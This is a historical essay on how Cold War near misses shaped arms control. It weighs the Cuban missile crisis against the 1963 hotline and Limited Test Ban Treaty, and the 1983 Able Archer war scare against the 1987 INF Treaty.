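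But the change was selective. The Soviet government accepted a teletype line on its own, after both leaders had felt the lack of one in October. Yet in August 1963, with relations much warmer, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin still insisted that measures against surprise attack be combined with some actual disarmament. If warmer relations alone explained the change, the Soviet government should have dropped that condition too. A teletype line was easier to accept than observation posts because it reveals nothing about what lies inside Soviet territory, but this was also true in July 1962, when the Soviet government refused to accept the line separately. The crisis seems the most likely reason for the difference.

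The two sides moved quickly once they had agreed in principle. Their chief delegates met privately on 9 April, four days after the Soviet acceptance, and signed the agreement on 20 June. The line opened on 30 August. Hostility elsewhere did not prevent the agreement. On 26 April, as the American delegate first spoke of a possible agreement, his Soviet counterpart made what Clemens and Griffiths call a "blistering attack" on the Western powers.

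The line carried typed messages because, according to Time, Kennedy feared that a few heated words over a telephone could lead to war. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each leader wrote in his own language, and translators worked at the receiving end. In October 1962 such a line would have eliminated most of the eleven and a half hours that Khrushchev's letter spent in transit, though the letter would still have needed translating. The second, contradictory letter would also have arrived faster, and Kennedy could have used the line to ask which of the two Khrushchev meant.

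### The submarine that nobody in Washington knew about

Some accounts now explain the hotline with an episode that its American negotiators had never heard of. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, for example, uses the story of B-59, a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing with depth charges on 27 October, to show why the line was needed. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using a nuclear torpedo. In this version, only a veto by Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, stopped him.

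A crew member's recollection in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002) is less clear-cut. In it, Savitsky shouts that they will blast the ships and die, then controls his anger, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface. The National Security Archive notes that the Americans did not know about the danger at the time. Arkhipov (1997) recalled in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the first press report on the submarines' mission appeared in mid-1995. The story spread widely only in 2002, after Mozgovoi's book and a conference in Havana.

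The B-59 incident may have been the most serious near miss of the crisis, but it cannot have contributed to any fear that the two governments shared in 1963. The hotline would not have helped much, since it connected the two capitals and the submarine could not receive messages from either. Kennedy based his remark that events might have become unmanageable on dangers he knew about, such as the American aircraft that strayed over the Soviet Far East during the crisis, for which he apologised to Khrushchev. The later discovery of the B-59 incident suggests that he had, if anything, underestimated the risk.

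### Five years of arguing about a test ban

The campaign for a nuclear test ban had older causes than the Cuban missile crisis. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo, in the Pacific, exploded with the force of fifteen million tons of TNT, almost twice what its designers expected. It spread dangerous radioactive fallout over about 5,000 square miles and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how worry about fallout grew into a worldwide protest movement, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. A tentative government study in 2001 estimated that fallout from the 1950s might have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

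The Soviet Union proposed a ban on nuclear tests in May 1955, as part of a larger disarmament plan. Eisenhower was interested partly for the sake of his country's reputation. He had complained to his advisers in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In the summer of 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT), and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Negotiations opened at the end of October, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing while they talked.

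The United States and the Soviet Union soon quarrelled about how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. An American error made the dispute worse. Air Force scientists concluded from tests in late 1958 that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva experts had believed, so far more tremors would need checking. Soviet delegates rightly disputed the figures, but because the work was highly classified, several years passed before anyone discovered that the estimates were too high.

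Even so, by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty, with a pause in the smallest underground tests. They left the number of inspections and the length of the pause to be settled at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement at the summit. Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin, and Kennedy followed two weeks later. Both confrontations pushed a test ban further away, so confrontation does not always bring rivals to the negotiating table.

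Yet by the autumn of 1962 the two sides were closer than ever. The United States was offering a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and it no longer asked for inspectors to police it. In an earlier letter, also titled *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) and dated 28 September, Khrushchev said he would sign such a treaty if all sides also refrained from underground tests for a fixed time, perhaps five years, while they negotiated about them. If those talks failed and the United States resumed underground tests, he would consider himself free to test anywhere. He refused to leave underground tests out altogether because, he wrote, the public would think the arms race was ending while states went on perfecting their weapons below ground.

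In his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* of 8 October, Kennedy replied that he could not send the Senate a treaty that might lapse in this way. But he thought they were "within striking distance" of a ban in the three environments, and suggested 1 January 1963 as a target. About a week later American analysts identified the missiles in Cuba.

### From the crisis to the treaty

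Both leaders quickly took up the test ban. Khrushchev raised it during the crisis, in his letter of 27 October, calling the two positions "very close together". The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the next day he wrote more generally that he wanted to continue discussing disarmament and a prohibition of nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that a test ban should be among the priorities. If fear alone could produce an agreement, it was most likely to do so then.

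Eight months of haggling followed. On 19 December Khrushchev dropped his opposition to inspections and offered two or three a year, saying he wanted to help Kennedy with opinion at home. Kennedy answered that he needed eight to ten and that his ambassador had never mentioned any other figure, evidently to correct a different impression in Moscow. American, British and Soviet representatives met in New York for two and a half weeks in January, until the Soviet side broke off the talks. In April the Western side lowered its demand to seven, and a Soviet negotiator called the debate "a sheer waste of time".

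| Period | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept | Inspections a year the United States wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1961 | Usually 3 | Usually 20 |
| Late 1961 to autumn 1962 | None | 12 to 20 |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| April 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
| July 1963 | None | Demand dropped in favour of a partial ban |

According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy would have considered six or even five visits a year, so by the spring the true gap may have been as small as two. Washington and Moscow still did not close it. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". He had hidden that weakness before October, and the crisis can only have made it more embarrassing. Fear of nuclear war may have made him want an agreement more, but it gave him no reason to trust American inspectors.

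Contacts continued despite the public quarrel. In March, scientists from the three countries met privately in London. They found no formula for an agreement but, according to Clemens and Griffiths, convinced one another that their governments wanted a treaty. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev in April and May proposing high-level talks, and he agreed.

Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union, said that the two countries shared a "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. He also said the planned hotline could prevent dangerous delays and misreadings in a crisis. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt and praised it in *Pravda*, the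 party newspaper. At about the same time, his government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Khrushchev's public welcome was a change from the 1950s. Malenkov had retracted his warning about nuclear war within weeks in 1954, and Soviet scientists had dismissed Eisenhower's as a trick.

In a speech in Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev dropped the condition that had divided them in September and said he would accept a ban in the three environments without a pause in underground testing. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. Burr and Montford write that until late spring he had rejected a limited ban out of hand, which seems too strong, since he had offered to sign one with a five-year pause attached. Still, the speech reversed his position, because he had earlier called a treaty with no limits on underground tests impossible.

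The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Averell Harriman led the American delegation, with instructions to seek the widest ban he could get. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, recount that Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection, comparing American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The Americans also telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew who understood underground tests, but nobody answered. The negotiators settled on the limited ban within ten days, and the pact was reduced to a promise to consult allies. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

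### Fallout, detection and China

Fear over Cuba was one of several causes of the treaty, and each explains a different part of it. Concern about fallout explains why the treaty banned only the tests that spread radioactive dust. Kennedy cited fallout as a reason for a partial ban in his letter of 8 October, before the crisis. But the public had been angry about fallout since 1954, and that anger had not produced a treaty in 1958, 1960 or 1961. The four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, so public pressure was probably at its highest that year, but it had been high before.

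The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two sides disagreed over how to verify them, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's account in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025). Instruments could not yet tell every underground explosion from an earthquake, at least not well enough to satisfy the Americans. Each side could monitor the other's above-ground tests from a distance, and Khrushchev noted in September 1962 that Washington had accepted this. (This monitoring had its own risks. The plane that strayed over Soviet territory during the crisis was collecting air samples from Soviet tests.) Better detection had therefore made the treaty possible before the Cuban crisis frightened anyone.

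China may best explain the timing. Kennedy feared a world with fifteen or twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, and China worried him most. He hoped that a treaty would isolate Beijing or slow its bomb programme. Khrushchev was quarrelling with Mao Zedong, and in July 1963 a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking his policies while Harriman negotiated in the same city. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to show that China was the country refusing to cooperate. This would explain why Khrushchev made a concession in July that he had not made in December, when the memory of the crisis was fresher. The explanation remains partly conjecture, because Khrushchev brushed aside American hints about joint action against the Chinese programme and said that a nuclear China would be "more restrained".

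Burr and Montford, and Kimball and Boese, all say the crisis made both governments more eager to reach an agreement, and the letters support this. The crisis also seems to have changed how each leader judged the other, which helps to explain why Khrushchev believed Kennedy's conciliatory speech in June 1963. Many Americans credited Kennedy with facing down the Russians, so he could probably defend a treaty with them more easily than before. If so, the story of American victory, which Lebow and Stein blame for encouraging the arms race, also helped to get the test ban through the Senate.

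### What went on as before

In October 1962 the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles able to reach the United States from its own territory. By the end of the decade it had more than a thousand, and in the early 1970s it had more than the Americans. Soviet designers had begun work on some of the new missiles before the crisis, so humiliation over Cuba cannot account for the whole programme. But it gave the advocates of a larger force a powerful example of the consequences of weakness, and the crisis certainly did not slow the build-up. Even on the day after the test ban talks ended, Khrushchev said the treaty "does not mean an end of the arms race", as *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War* (1963) reports.

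Nuclear testing also continued, underground, for about three more decades. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April 1963 that the United States could keep its lead only by testing in every environment, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject the treaty. Kennedy won their support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine, which helped both countries develop new weapons.

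Kimball and Boese add that the partial test ban weakened the pressure for a full ban, because it removed the part of the arms race that people could see and that made them fear for their children's health. Khrushchev had predicted something similar in September 1962 and gave this as his reason for refusing a partial ban. France and China never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

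The fear of October 1962 therefore led both governments to address only some of what had made the crisis dangerous. They agreed to communicate faster and to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but neither gave up a weapon it wanted. Each could still treat the other's new missiles as a reason to build more, because a leader who fears war can conclude that he needs a larger arsenal to prevent it.

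### Without the crisis

The state of the negotiations before the Cuban missile crisis suggests that the test ban hardly depended on it. The two sides disagreed on only one point. Kennedy hoped to finish by 1 January 1963, but they signed seven months after that date. A supporter of the groundwork view could reasonably say that the crisis did not speed up the treaty.

Without the Cuban crisis, the two sides might have clashed over Berlin instead. In his letter of 28 September, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he had put the German question "on ice" until after the American elections in November and would then return to it. He still wanted Western troops out of West Berlin. The U-2 affair had already wrecked one near-agreement on testing, and the Berlin confrontation of 1961 had ended the moratorium, so a third quarrel could easily have prevented a test ban. After Cuba, Khrushchev issued no more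 ultimatums over Berlin, so the crisis may have helped the test ban most by making another crisis less likely.

Without the crisis, and with Berlin quiet, a treaty like that of August 1963 would probably have come within a year or two of its actual date. Fallout, better detection and the Soviet quarrel with China would still have favored a treaty, and its text would have been much the same. If there had been a new confrontation over Berlin, a delay of three or four years seems more likely. Different leaders would then have concluded the treaty, since Kennedy was killed in November 1963 and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. A full test ban was out of reach in 1963 even after the crisis, and nothing suggests that it would have been closer had the crisis not happened.

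The hotline owed more to Cuba. By July 1962 both governments had asked for a link, and it cost almost nothing, but neither had proposed setting it up separately, and the Soviet Union had refused to detach it from a stalled disarmament plan. Without the crisis, they might have waited for another emergency, perhaps the Middle East war of 1967. At the latest, they would probably have agreed on it in 1971, when they signed a set of measures against accidental war alongside their talks on limiting missiles. A delay of four to eight years is therefore a fair guess. In the meantime, American presidents would have continued to send urgent messages to Moscow through an embassy and listen for replies on the radio.

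## The 1983 war scare and the return to arms control

In November 1983 part of the Soviet air force went on alert while NATO rehearsed a nuclear war, and hardly anyone in the West noticed. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles. Some scholars argue that the alert helped lead to the treaty because President Ronald Reagan learned how frightened Soviet leaders were and changed his policy towards them. If they are right, a near miss can lead to agreement even when only one side felt the danger at the time. But historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were, and the evidence that their fear changed Reagan's mind is weaker than this account suggests.

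### Watching for a surprise attack

Relations had been getting worse since December 1979, when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe. NATO meant them as an answer to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile aimed at the same region. The Pershing II worried Moscow most. Herbert Meyer, a senior American intelligence official, wrote in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2013) that it could hit Moscow in about ten minutes, roughly as long as some Soviet leaders needed to get out of their chairs. (Officially, its range fell short of the city.)

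Reagan took office in January 1981 as a critic of détente and arms control. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later that month he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a space-based missile defence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) quotes the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, who thought the speech infuriated Soviet leaders and the defence plan scared them. Their planners could imagine accurate new American missiles destroying most of the Soviet arsenal on the ground, and the planned defence stopping the rest. American strategists had warned twenty years earlier that missile defences posed much the same danger.

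Yuri Andropov ran the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, until 1982 and became Soviet leader that November. Under him the KGB had made detecting a surprise attack its main task, through a programme it called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad were to look for unusually full car parks at government offices, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and the removal of historical documents to hardened vaults. In a February 1983 cable quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Moscow told them the work was now "of particularly grave importance". The programme also included a computer model that compared the two sides' strength using 40,000 weighted factors and by 1984 put Soviet power at 45 per cent of American power.

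The cable came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He never thought an attack was coming, and the Nuclear Museum quotes his remark that the London end of the operation sometimes looked more like the Marx Brothers than Dr. Strangelove. He later explained that KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, so Moscow could mistake reports filed out of obedience for evidence of a planned attack.

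On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German allies in private that Moscow had been certain it was a spy plane. In late October a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and the United States invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada. The first Pershing II missiles were due in West Germany within weeks.

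### The alert in November

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, Soviet forces overran Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe and, when those failed, with an all-out attack. Jones (2013) published the exercise records in *The 1983 War Scare* under the heading "Blue's use of nuclear weapons did not stop Orange's aggression" (Blue was NATO and Orange was the Soviet side).

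The nuclear phase of the exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. NATO had changed its message formats that year, and it simulated moving its forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert. In earlier years, the forces had started at general alert. Soviet planners expected an attacker to hide preparations behind an exercise, as the Soviet Union had done before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

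*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest official account of the Soviet response. The Office of the Historian reprints the study's list of alert measures, with many lines still blacked out. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier years. From 4 to 10 November the air force suspended all other flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft were kept at thirty minutes' readiness around the clock. On 8 or 9 November Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases.

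American commanders saw only fragments of this. Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, learned on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron had asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance, and Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading real weapons it had never carried before. When his commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise American readiness in response, Perroots advised him to wait.

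In December Perroots learned from a second intelligence report that the Soviet Fourth Air Army had also gone on alert during the exercise, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a memorandum of January 1989, which the Office of the Historian printed in 2021, he wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised had he known this in November. According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from the alert level that NATO was simulating. If Minter had armed his aircraft as a precaution, the analysts, who were looking for disguised preparations there, would have seen real ones.

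### How dangerous it was

Perroots's memorandum prompted the board's study. After reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, the board concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The government released most of the study in 2015, after a twelve-year campaign by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) presented the study as the strongest evidence yet of real danger. The board was more careful. It had little doubt that Able Archer worried the Soviets, but found the depth of the worry "difficult to gauge".

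Much of the study criticises American intelligence rather than describing Soviet fear. In May and August 1984, the intelligence agencies had told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and that talk of war was mostly propaganda against the new missiles. The board thought the agencies should have weighed the harm of each possible mistake as well as its likelihood. In a hypothetical case, analysts might see only a 20% chance that the fear was genuine, but wrongly dismissing it would do ten times as much harm as wrongly believing it. The expected harm would then be 2 from dismissing the fear (20% of 10) and 0.8 from taking it seriously (80% of 1), so even analysts who doubted the fear would have reason to act on it.

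The historian Simon Miles, the leading critic of the war-scare account, used East German, Czechoslovak and other archives, along with interviews with Soviet officers, to argue that Soviet leaders never feared an attack that week. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) traces most of the case for a near miss to four published versions of Gordievsky's recollections. No one has found the telegram Gordievsky remembered. According to Miles, RYaN was still a research project. Kryuchkov told the East Germans a month before the exercise that the basic decisions about RYaN had yet to be made, and the KGB did not finalize its list of 292 indicators until 1986.

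Miles also shows that the East German military knew the exercise script in advance and judged that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the world situation. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear-release network and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner, but its meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mainly with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, a member, said that Able Archer never came before it. In September, a Soviet duty officer dismissed a false warning of American missiles, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Miles thinks people expecting an attack would have been unlikely to do so. Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny all used some Eastern sources and reached broadly similar conclusions.

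This is a strong case against the popular story that the Kremlin nearly fired first, but a weaker one against the possibility that the crisis could have escalated lower down the chain of command. As Perroots pointed out, Gordievsky knew nothing of the air force alert, so discrediting Gordievsky does not weaken the evidence from the intercepted messages. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles 2021), a reply to the release of Perroots's memorandum, argued that the evidence did not prove that the aircraft in East Germany carried live nuclear weapons. That is fair, but it did not discuss the December report on the Fourth Air Army.

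Two of the sceptics' other arguments are open to doubt. Miles says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned nuclear, which would be odd if Soviet leaders feared a disguised attack. But the board dated the return to normal to 11 November, the last day of the exercise, and elsewhere in the same article Miles dates the nuclear phase to 7 to 11 November. American analysts had also reasoned that Moscow could not have expected war, because it alerted only selected air units. The board found that they had assumed any unit they had no information about was not on alert. Miles reports that some intercontinental missile bases also raised their readiness and practised launches, though their officers heard that the reason was the Soviet national holiday on 7 November.

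In *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass, 2017), Nate Jones, who edited the Archive's documents, suggested that unreleased files might show even greater danger. Barrass, who had studied the subject as a member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replied that the committee's fullest report, still secret, would not help Jones's case. He added that the Soviet General Staff expected a surprise attack to start with Pershing IIs, and none was operational until December.

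The most important records are still unavailable. Russia has never generally opened the KGB's archives, and many Soviet military papers from 1983 remain secret. The US State Department has also withdrawn some evidence it had published. The official volume containing Perroots's memorandum disappeared from the department's website in 2022, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, and returned in January 2025 without the memorandum. The department had cut fifteen pages without public notice, and later cited a court ruling that the CIA need not release the original. The National Security Archive has republished the missing pages.

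Most likely, Soviet leaders worried for several years that the United States was gaining the ability to strike first, but did not expect an attack during Able Archer. Some of their commanders still took precautions that would have become dangerous if the Americans had matched them. So the episode may well have been a near miss, but it was not a crisis like Cuba, since no American leader believed that war was close.

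### What Reagan knew, and when

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a speech on relations with Moscow that sounded quite unlike his "evil empire" speech. He called reducing the risk of war, especially nuclear war, "priority number one". He also imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding that they all wanted much the same things. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argued that this was a real change of policy, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. She attributed it to a series of shocks in autumn 1983 that made Reagan fear a nuclear war nobody intended. In her account, Able Archer was the last and most serious of these shocks.

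Jonathan DiCicco, another political scientist, suggested in 2011 how this might have worked. Each side saw itself as peaceful and the other as the aggressor. This view is hard to change because whatever the rival does to defend itself looks like preparation for an attack. But an aggressor is not expected to fear its victim, so DiCicco argued that Reagan's view began to change when he learned that Soviet leaders feared him.

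Reagan's diary offers some support. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to tell them, without being soft, that nobody in Washington intended to attack. He had talked to George Shultz, his secretary of state, about a channel to Moscow outside the bureaucracy. Early in 1984, according to talking points quoted by the National Security Archive, he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only blustering. On 14 June he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he would like to explore this with them face to face.

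However, none of these passages mentions Able Archer. The Office of the Historian looked for papers telling Reagan or his senior advisers about the Soviet alert and found only one intelligence bulletin, dated 10 November. American intelligence did not grasp the extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise. Reagan probably did hear that people returning from Moscow had found great anxiety there, since Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, told him so in a memorandum on 16 November. The diary entry two days later fits those travellers' reports at least as well as the alert.

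Both sides would like to cite McFarlane, but he gave three different accounts. In December 1988 he said that he had discussed Gordievsky's reports with Reagan several times, but that neither they nor the war scare had changed the president's policy. Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and saw no reason to give way in either case. McFarlane then told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that he could not remember hearing about Able Archer while in office. In 2009 he recalled that the Soviet reaction had been on Reagan's mind during a trip through Asia from 8 to 14 November 1983, and that they had discussed it on Air Force One. The last account best supports Fischer's argument, but McFarlane gave it a quarter of a century after the events, and it has Reagan worrying about an alert that his intelligence services had not yet pieced together.

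The clearest sign that Reagan took the Soviet measures seriously is his reaction to a June 1984 memorandum from William Casey, the director of the CIA. It listed civil defence drills, delayed troop rotations and an end to the army's help with the harvest. Casey noted that these steps were a heavy burden on Moscow, so they were unlikely to be mere bluster. According to McFarlane, Reagan found them "really scary". But this was five months after the January speech, and five days after the diary entry about going face to face. In August, while testing a microphone before a radio address, Reagan joked that he had outlawed Russia and would begin bombing in five minutes, which suggests he may not have fully absorbed how frightened Moscow was.

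### Other reasons for the change

Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the new missiles for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Even his "evil empire" speech called for the eventual elimination of nuclear arsenals. On 11 November 1983, as Able Archer ended, he told the Japanese parliament that a nuclear war could never be won and must never be fought. He had said almost the same on the radio in April 1982.

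Other things also frightened Reagan that autumn. On 10 October he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Lawrence, Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". A few weeks later scientists announced research suggesting that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter. Then his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his senior military adviser, General John Vessey, briefed him on the American nuclear war plan. He called the briefing a most sobering experience. He recorded it on 18 November, the day Fischer's supporters cite most often, in the same diary entry as his remark about Soviet paranoia.

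The return to negotiation was also planned. McFarlane said that Reagan had always intended to rebuild American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, and that the January 1984 speech was a natural step in that plan. Reagan had held a long private meeting with the Soviet ambassador in February 1983. The State Department (2021) says that documents from January 1983 onwards show how officials worked out a four-part agenda covering arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries. By January 1984 Congress had paid for much of the build-up and the first missiles were in Europe, so Reagan could say that he was negotiating from strength. He also faced an election that November, against opponents who called him reckless.

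These explanations do not all account for the same things. The election helps explain why Reagan gave a conciliatory televised speech in January, but it hardly explains what he wrote in his private diary. The plan explains why he wanted to negotiate once he felt strong, but not why he began to wonder whether the Soviets were afraid. The war scare seems the best explanation for that curiosity, as long as the scare means several years of reports about Soviet anxiety rather than the five days of Able Archer in November. Without Able Archer, Reagan would probably have given much the same speech.

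### From the walkout to the treaty

If Soviet leaders were frightened in November 1983, their fear did not lead them to negotiate. On 23 November, the day after West Germany's parliament approved the new missiles, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on medium-range weapons. In December the Soviet side declined to set a date for resuming the talks on long-range weapons. Soviet officials dismissed Reagan's January 1984 speech as propaganda, whereas Khrushchev had publicly praised Kennedy's speech at American University in 1963. The only notable agreement of 1984 let the two governments fax documents over the hotline. Reagan had proposed it in May 1983, six months before the alert.

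The talks resumed because both governments wanted something from them. In January 1985 Shultz met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, who told him that the threat from the Strategic Defense Initiative was "clear almost to the point of being primitive". They agreed to new negotiations on nuclear and space weapons. By then Reagan had won his second term, and the walkout had failed to keep the missiles out of Europe. American analysts had argued in 1983 that Moscow worried less about an immediate attack than about the military balance five to ten years ahead, and Gromyko's complaint is consistent with that view.

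The new talks opened on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He therefore cannot have prompted Reagan's speech or the decision to resume negotiations, which supports Fischer's argument. That November he and Reagan met in Geneva and declared jointly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. They also asked their experts to study the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk. A month earlier, after Gordievsky had escaped to Britain, a few American officials had received his full account of Soviet fears. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board mentioned the account and the summit one after the other, but gave no evidence that the account had influenced the summit.

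In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to exchange notices of missile launches and similar information. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had promoted the idea since the early 1980s. The centres addressed the general problem of 1983, that one side might mistake a routine activity for an attack, but the 1987 agreement did not require notice of nuclear exercises. Some American officials had thought in March 1984 that it would be wise to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises, but the two governments did not agree to give notice of major strategic exercises until 1989. Even then, the rule covered exercises with heavy bombers, not exercises like the one in 1983, in which headquarters sent one another messages.

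The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing II and the SS-20. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases. The treaty was in substance the offer Reagan had made in 1981, extended to shorter-range missiles.

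Most of the concessions came from Moscow. Gorbachev at first insisted that any such treaty come with limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 broke down over this. He dropped the condition in February 1987. He also accepted regular inspections on Soviet soil, whereas Khrushchev, in the test-ban talks after Cuba, had offered no more than two or three a year and then withdrawn the offer. Gorbachev had many reasons, including a stagnant economy, advisers who believed that neither side could be safe at the other's expense and, after April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster. In February 1986 he called the world situation of the early 1980s perhaps the most explosive since the Second World War, so he felt some of the general alarm. But he said he had not known of any scare over Able Archer.

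Even without the 1983 alert, Gorbachev and Reagan would probably still have reached the INF Treaty, because Reagan had already offered its main terms. Without Gorbachev, the two sides would have gone on talking in Geneva after the alert, but a treaty by 1987 seems unlikely. Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, had agreed to the talks but showed no sign of giving up either condition. The scare may have had more effect on how Reagan dealt with Gorbachev. Several of Reagan's advisers suspected a trick, but he already thought that Soviet leaders might be sincerely afraid, which gave him a reason to disagree. This perhaps avoided some months of delay, though the size of the effect is hard to say.

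### A fear that the other side could not see

Knowledge of the 1983 war scare spread slowly and mostly in secret. During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that war was possible, told each other so in letters and announced the settlement in public.

| Date | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 1983 | Readers of one American intelligence bulletin | Some Soviet forces had raised their readiness |
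| December 1983 | Perroots and others with special clearance | The Fourth Air Army had prepared to use nuclear weapons |
| March and April 1984 | The British government, and Washington through it | The Soviet reaction to Able Archer might reflect real fear |
| June 1984 | Reagan | Casey's list of unusual Soviet measures |
| October 1985 | A small number of American officials | Gordievsky's full account |
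| August 1986 | Readers of *The Washington Post* | An outline of Gordievsky's story |
| 1988 | The general public | A published account of the scare over Able Archer |

The British took the war scare more seriously than the Americans did. In April 1984 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told her ministers to consider how to remove the danger that the Soviet Union might misread Western intentions and overreact. When the British ambassador raised the matter in Washington, State Department analysts prepared a sceptical briefing meant to discourage him. Some Americans suspected that the British only wanted Reagan to soften his language and delay the missiles. The National Security Archive found that the version of the May 1984 intelligence estimate prepared for NATO allies left out the Able Archer exercise, although NATO had run it and Britain had first reported the Soviet reaction.

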